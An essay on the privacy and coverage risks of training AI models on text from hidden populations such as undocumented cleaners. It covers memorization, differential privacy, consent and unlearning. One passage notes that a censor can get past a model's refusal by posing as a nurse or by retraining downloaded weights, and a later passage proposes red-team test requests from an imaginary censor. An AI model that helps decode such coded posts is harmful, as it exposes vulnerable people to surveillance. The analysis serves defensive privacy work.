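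A censor could use the same model to search a million public posts for coded ones. Suppose 1,000 posts are in code, and the model finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other posts, or about 10,000. Only about 8% of the flagged posts would be in code. The model would still help the censor, whose staff would have about 11,000 posts to read instead of a million. Thousands of people who had written ordinary posts, such as complaints about their in-laws, would also come under suspicion.

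The model may be more useful to the censor than to the nurse, because the nurse can ask her patient what he meant and the censor has nobody to ask. The argument that the police probably already have informers who can explain the code is strong for slang that anyone can look up, but weak for a code that changes every few months. A developer can't rely on the model to refuse to explain the code to censors, since a censor can pose as a nurse, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse. It would be safer to leave the code out of the training data and let the clinic teach it to its own staff.

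### Why rare text is easier to memorize

Including someone's text in training data exposes her directly if a model memorizes and repeats it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that an open model reproduced real email addresses from its training data in response to ordinary prompts.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why rare examples are especially at risk. A program learning to classify pictures of birds may see only one picture of a species, and it can't tell whether that species will come up again. Feldman proved that when there are many rare kinds, a program needs to memorize these single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. In one calculation with 50,000 examples, about 17% were the only one of their kind. The best possible error rate was about 15%, and a program that failed to fit those examples would have an error rate about 7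 points higher.

The only post by a live-in cleaner is an example of this kind. But Feldman's proof is about labels, such as the name of a bird, and a language model doesn't memorize every sentence that appears once in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured what models memorize by inserting invented biographies and other texts into training data up to 256 times. Memorization rose with the number of copies and fell with the size of the corpus. When a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already had most of the biography could recover the rest with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who had only a name did much worse. The cleaner may therefore be at greater risk from a supervisor who knows her street and shifts than from a stranger.

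These results weaken the case for two of the repairs for scarce text, copying it and rewriting it. Models trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed personal details. With many paraphrases, an attacker who had only a name could extract more from the larger model than when it was trained on exact copies. Placing the texts only in the first quarter of training protected the personal details because the model no longer retained them by the end, but it would presumably lose the clinic's policy as well.

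Rarer text is not always at greater risk of being memorized. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 95 languages and found that models often memorized less from languages with little text than from those with a lot. Languages with less text tended to have higher memorization only when compared with similar languages. Posts by cleaners might also be at more risk than similar posts by a larger group, but this is a guess.

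Researchers can also mistake a lucky prediction for memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models can reproduce predictable text they were never trained on, so a fair test needs a comparison with text from outside the training data. The distinction matters less to a person in hiding, because officers may go to somebody's door even if the address is wrong.

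If a model has memorized a text, a developer can try unlearning, which means adjusting the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the text, without retraining it from scratch. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on emails and court cases. In one experiment, they replaced only the area codes in phone numbers with a code that appeared once in the whole collection, while Houston's appeared 135,307 times. After unlearning, it was usually at least 20% easier to detect that the model had been trained on the emails with the rare code than on the originals. "Minority" in this experiment refers to a rare value in the data rather than a group of people, but a rare street or employer in a cleaner's story could have the same effect.

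### What a privacy guarantee costs

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result of training by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each training example can change the model and adding random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise.

The cap and the noise can both reduce accuracy most for small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With an ε of about 6, it recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Early in training, an 8's influence on the model before capping was at least four times that of a common digit, so the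 cap reduced the 8s' influence most. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, too few for the noise to average out. The cap alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining it with noise.

Later theory also links the loss to a group's size. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a lower limit on unfairness to a minority group:

unfairness ≥ constant ÷ (ε × √(n × p))

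Here n is the number of records and p is the group's share of them. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the limit rises tenfold. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) derive an upper limit on a group's error. The part of that limit due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share, so the same fall would raise that part a hundredfold. They also show that training on public data first may not help if the public data differ too much from the private data. For undocumented cleaners the two would differ a lot, because outsiders wrote most of the public text.

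Other experiments show that a group's size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy it loses. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that minority groups did not always lose more accuracy. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), privileged groups lost the most. A better method can also reduce the loss. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) keeps the cap from becoming too tight and reports much better accuracy for the worst-off class.

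Doing without the guarantee also carries risks, which may be greater for small groups. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a record in a set of colored digits and measured how well an attacker could detect it. The attacker could revise its estimate of the odds that the record was in the data by a factor of about 3.1 if the record belonged to a minority group, and 1.04 if it belonged to the majority. The paper's own defense, which removes the examples most at risk, removed more from minority groups, and the model then became less accurate for those groups.

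### Coverage, accuracy and privacy

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has a guarantee of this kind for its entire pretraining. Its developers tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorization. But it answered only 11% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a similar model without the guarantee. The developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

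Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when private models had failed to learn a fact, they made something up instead of leaving it out. When VaultGemma, a private model, wrote articles on scientific topics, Wikipedia supported about 40% of its claims, compared with 50% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which dates from before those Wikipedia articles existed.

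Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and with an ε of 13 or less the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. An ε of 30 guarantees very little privacy, since it allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of e^30, or about 10 trillion.

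A developer can't get around this by copying the cleaner's post 60 times, because the guarantee weakens with every copy. VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately, even when two stretches are identical. For one copy, the factor is e², or about 7. For seven copies, the most any document in its training data could have, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million. At that level the guarantee rules out little, though the real leakage may be far smaller.

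A developer therefore probably can't include the cleaner's post, have the model learn what it says, and also guarantee that the post leaves almost no trace. This is less of a problem when hundreds of people each post about the same thing, because the model can then learn it without relying on any one post, but few hidden populations have that many writers. The guarantee also doesn't protect secrets that a group shares. If 300 men use "the in-laws" to mean the police, a model can learn the code even though each man's post is protected.

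Another option is to train a model on members' posts with differential privacy and publish only the text it generates. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, found that models tuned under strong privacy wrote texts that were at least 77% shorter, less grammatical and less varied. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that performs almost as well as ordinary tuning, but a model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for a small group.

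### Who can agree

Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use a text only after its author has agreed. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may use it until the author objects. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that opt-out amounts to opting everybody in by default. People in hiding have a further problem with it, because to get an anonymous post removed, the author may have to prove that she wrote it. Opt-in has the opposite problem, since a drawer full of signed consent forms is a list of members. (The survey in Kampala avoided this by having men agree aloud and recording no names.)

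Even a clear refusal may have no effect. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined a large collection of captioned web images. Among samples from its 50 biggest sources, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

Hutiri and colleagues also object that consent to training is a single yes or no that covers every future use. They propose that rights holders set conditions, and that software check each request to the model against them. A cleaner could then allow her words to inform health advice but not to help anyone decode other people's posts. The proposal is about creative works, with music as its main example. For a hidden population, the check would be weak because the software would have to rely on what users say about their purpose. It is also hard to trace a model's answer back to particular training texts, so the check would work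 better in a retrieval system, which draws on passages that staff can identify.

Individual consent does not cover what a text reveals about others. One man can explain the code about vitamins and in-laws, but thousands depend on it. Hutiri and colleagues mention communities that look after traditional songs together rather than treating them as anyone's property, and a code is similar. Collective consent, in which a group decides through an assembly or an organization, fits this case better, but the people who can safely attend an assembly are the ones with the least to hide. One reasonable approach is to let each person decide about her own story and to leave out shared secrets unless an organization that members trust agrees to include them. The organization's agreement should never override an individual's refusal.

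Withdrawal raises the same issue. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that when a developer makes a model unlearn one text but leaves similar texts in the data, much of the text's influence remains. A woman who withdraws her account therefore can't take back what her friends also described. If many members of a group withdraw, they can also distort the model's picture of those who stay. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues tested this with 4,000 fictitious people in *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026). If most of the people who ask to be forgotten are old and rich, for example, the model may start to associate old age with having less money. Their method reduced a measure of this bias to 6.4, compared with 25.2 for a leading alternative. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image model made to forget a whole demographic group shifted its predictions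 onto a related one. A chatbot that had forgotten undocumented cleaners might similarly treat them like other immigrants.

### Refusal and silence

Members have good reasons to refuse, and they don't owe a company an account of their lives. Some would risk deportation, which can end the life they have built, for the modest gain of better advice from a chatbot. Conditions can also change after a person consents. Immigrants enrolled in Medicaid before the government passed their data to the Department of Homeland Security, and developers can't easily remove a text from a trained model if a new government changes the rules. People with little to fear may refuse for the sake of others, because what they explain about avoiding the police could help the police find those still in hiding.

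The argument against refusing to be recorded is that other people will still write about the group. Police departments publish press releases, reporters cover raids, and a model draws on both to answer questions about undocumented cleaners. A member who refuses leaves these accounts unchallenged, which also affects other members, some of whom may want to be heard.

This is a strong reason to invite people to contribute, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to accept. A developer could also make corrections without them, by giving police press releases less weight or training the model to point out when an account comes from the police. A legal aid organization could publish a correction under its own name.

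### Corrections that record nobody new

**Stating what the model does not know.** A chatbot could tell the cleaner what the law says about emergency care, add that it has little first-hand information about how this clinic treats people without papers, and suggest that someone phone the clinic without giving a name. This would be far better than inventing a policy. Tucker's argument is a reason not to go further, because a chatbot that refused to discuss the fever at all would exclude her in another way.

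It is hard to get the model to detect the gap. Training rewards it for matching the people who write, so it could confidently estimate trust in clinics at 70% and be right about those people. Nothing in their posts shows that 8,000 others are missing. A developer would have to supply that information from another source, such as estimates of the group's size. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether training models to express uncertainty makes them invent less, but they expect it could help without removing the risk. The chatbot should also give the warning without asking about anyone's immigration status.

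**Retrieval from what the community has published.** Organizations of immigrants already publish leaflets on patients' rights and lists of clinics. A chatbot that looks these up can give the cleaner current advice from people she might trust, and the organization can correct or delete a page without anybody retraining a model. Its members have already decided what outsiders may read, but they may not have expected a chatbot to make an obscure page easy to find, so the developer should ask them first. A service that stores the cleaner's question about clinics for people without papers, along with her phone number, also creates a new record of her.

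A model can report published statistics, such as KFF's figure for avoided medical care, as long as it gives the date and explains who was asked. That figure doesn't reveal any individual's answer. Tables that cover only a few people are riskier. If a report on one town lists a single live-in cleaner who distrusts the police, her employer may recognize her.

Differential privacy works much better for statistics than for training. In a survey of 500 people, a standard method with an ε of 1 adds random noise of about one person to a count. This changes a percentage by about 0.2 points, far less than the 10-point margin of error of a typical respondent-driven sample.

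**Bounds instead of a single figure.** Suppose researchers can observe a fraction f of a group, and a fraction y of those people say yes. The true share must then lie between two limits:

lowest possible share = f × y

highest possible share = f × y + (1 − f)

The lower limit is the result if everyone unobserved would say no, and the upper limit is the result if they would all say yes. If researchers observe 20% of a group and 70% of those people say yes, the limits are 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, and 0.14 + 0.8, or 94%. The gap between the limits always equals the unobserved share of the group, here 80 percentage points, and researchers can narrow it only by observing more people or making an assumption.

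| Assumption about the people who don't write | Share of the whole group who trust clinics |
|---|---|
| None | 14% to 94% |
| They trust clinics no more than the writers do | 14% to 70% |
| Their level of trust is within 40 points of the writers' | 38% to 94% |
| Both of these | 38% to 70% |

A range from 14% to 94% shows that the posts can't settle whether most of the group trusts clinics. A chatbot's answer of 70% would hide this uncertainty. The table also lets readers choose which assumption they believe. Brayne's findings on system avoidance make the second row plausible, but the limit of 40 points would need support from a survey. The range becomes much narrower when most people are observable. If researchers could observe 90% of the group, and 70% of those people said yes, it would be 63% to 73%.

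The range also depends on the size of the group. If the 2,000 writers come from a group that could have anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000 people, the range without further assumptions widens to between 7% and 97%.

Citizens who were once undocumented could write test questions for a model with little risk to themselves. They would know which mistakes do harm, such as telling a cleaner to bring identification that she doesn't need. For some questions, the correct answer should be that the model doesn't know. The test could also include requests from an imaginary censor to decode posts, which the model would pass if it failed to decode them.

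Testing a model doesn't require collecting anyone's story, but it has limits. Former members of the population may not know what has changed since they got their papers. And if a model decodes nothing in 300 randomly chosen attempts, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%, but a censor with a million posts could still get up to 10,000 of them decoded.
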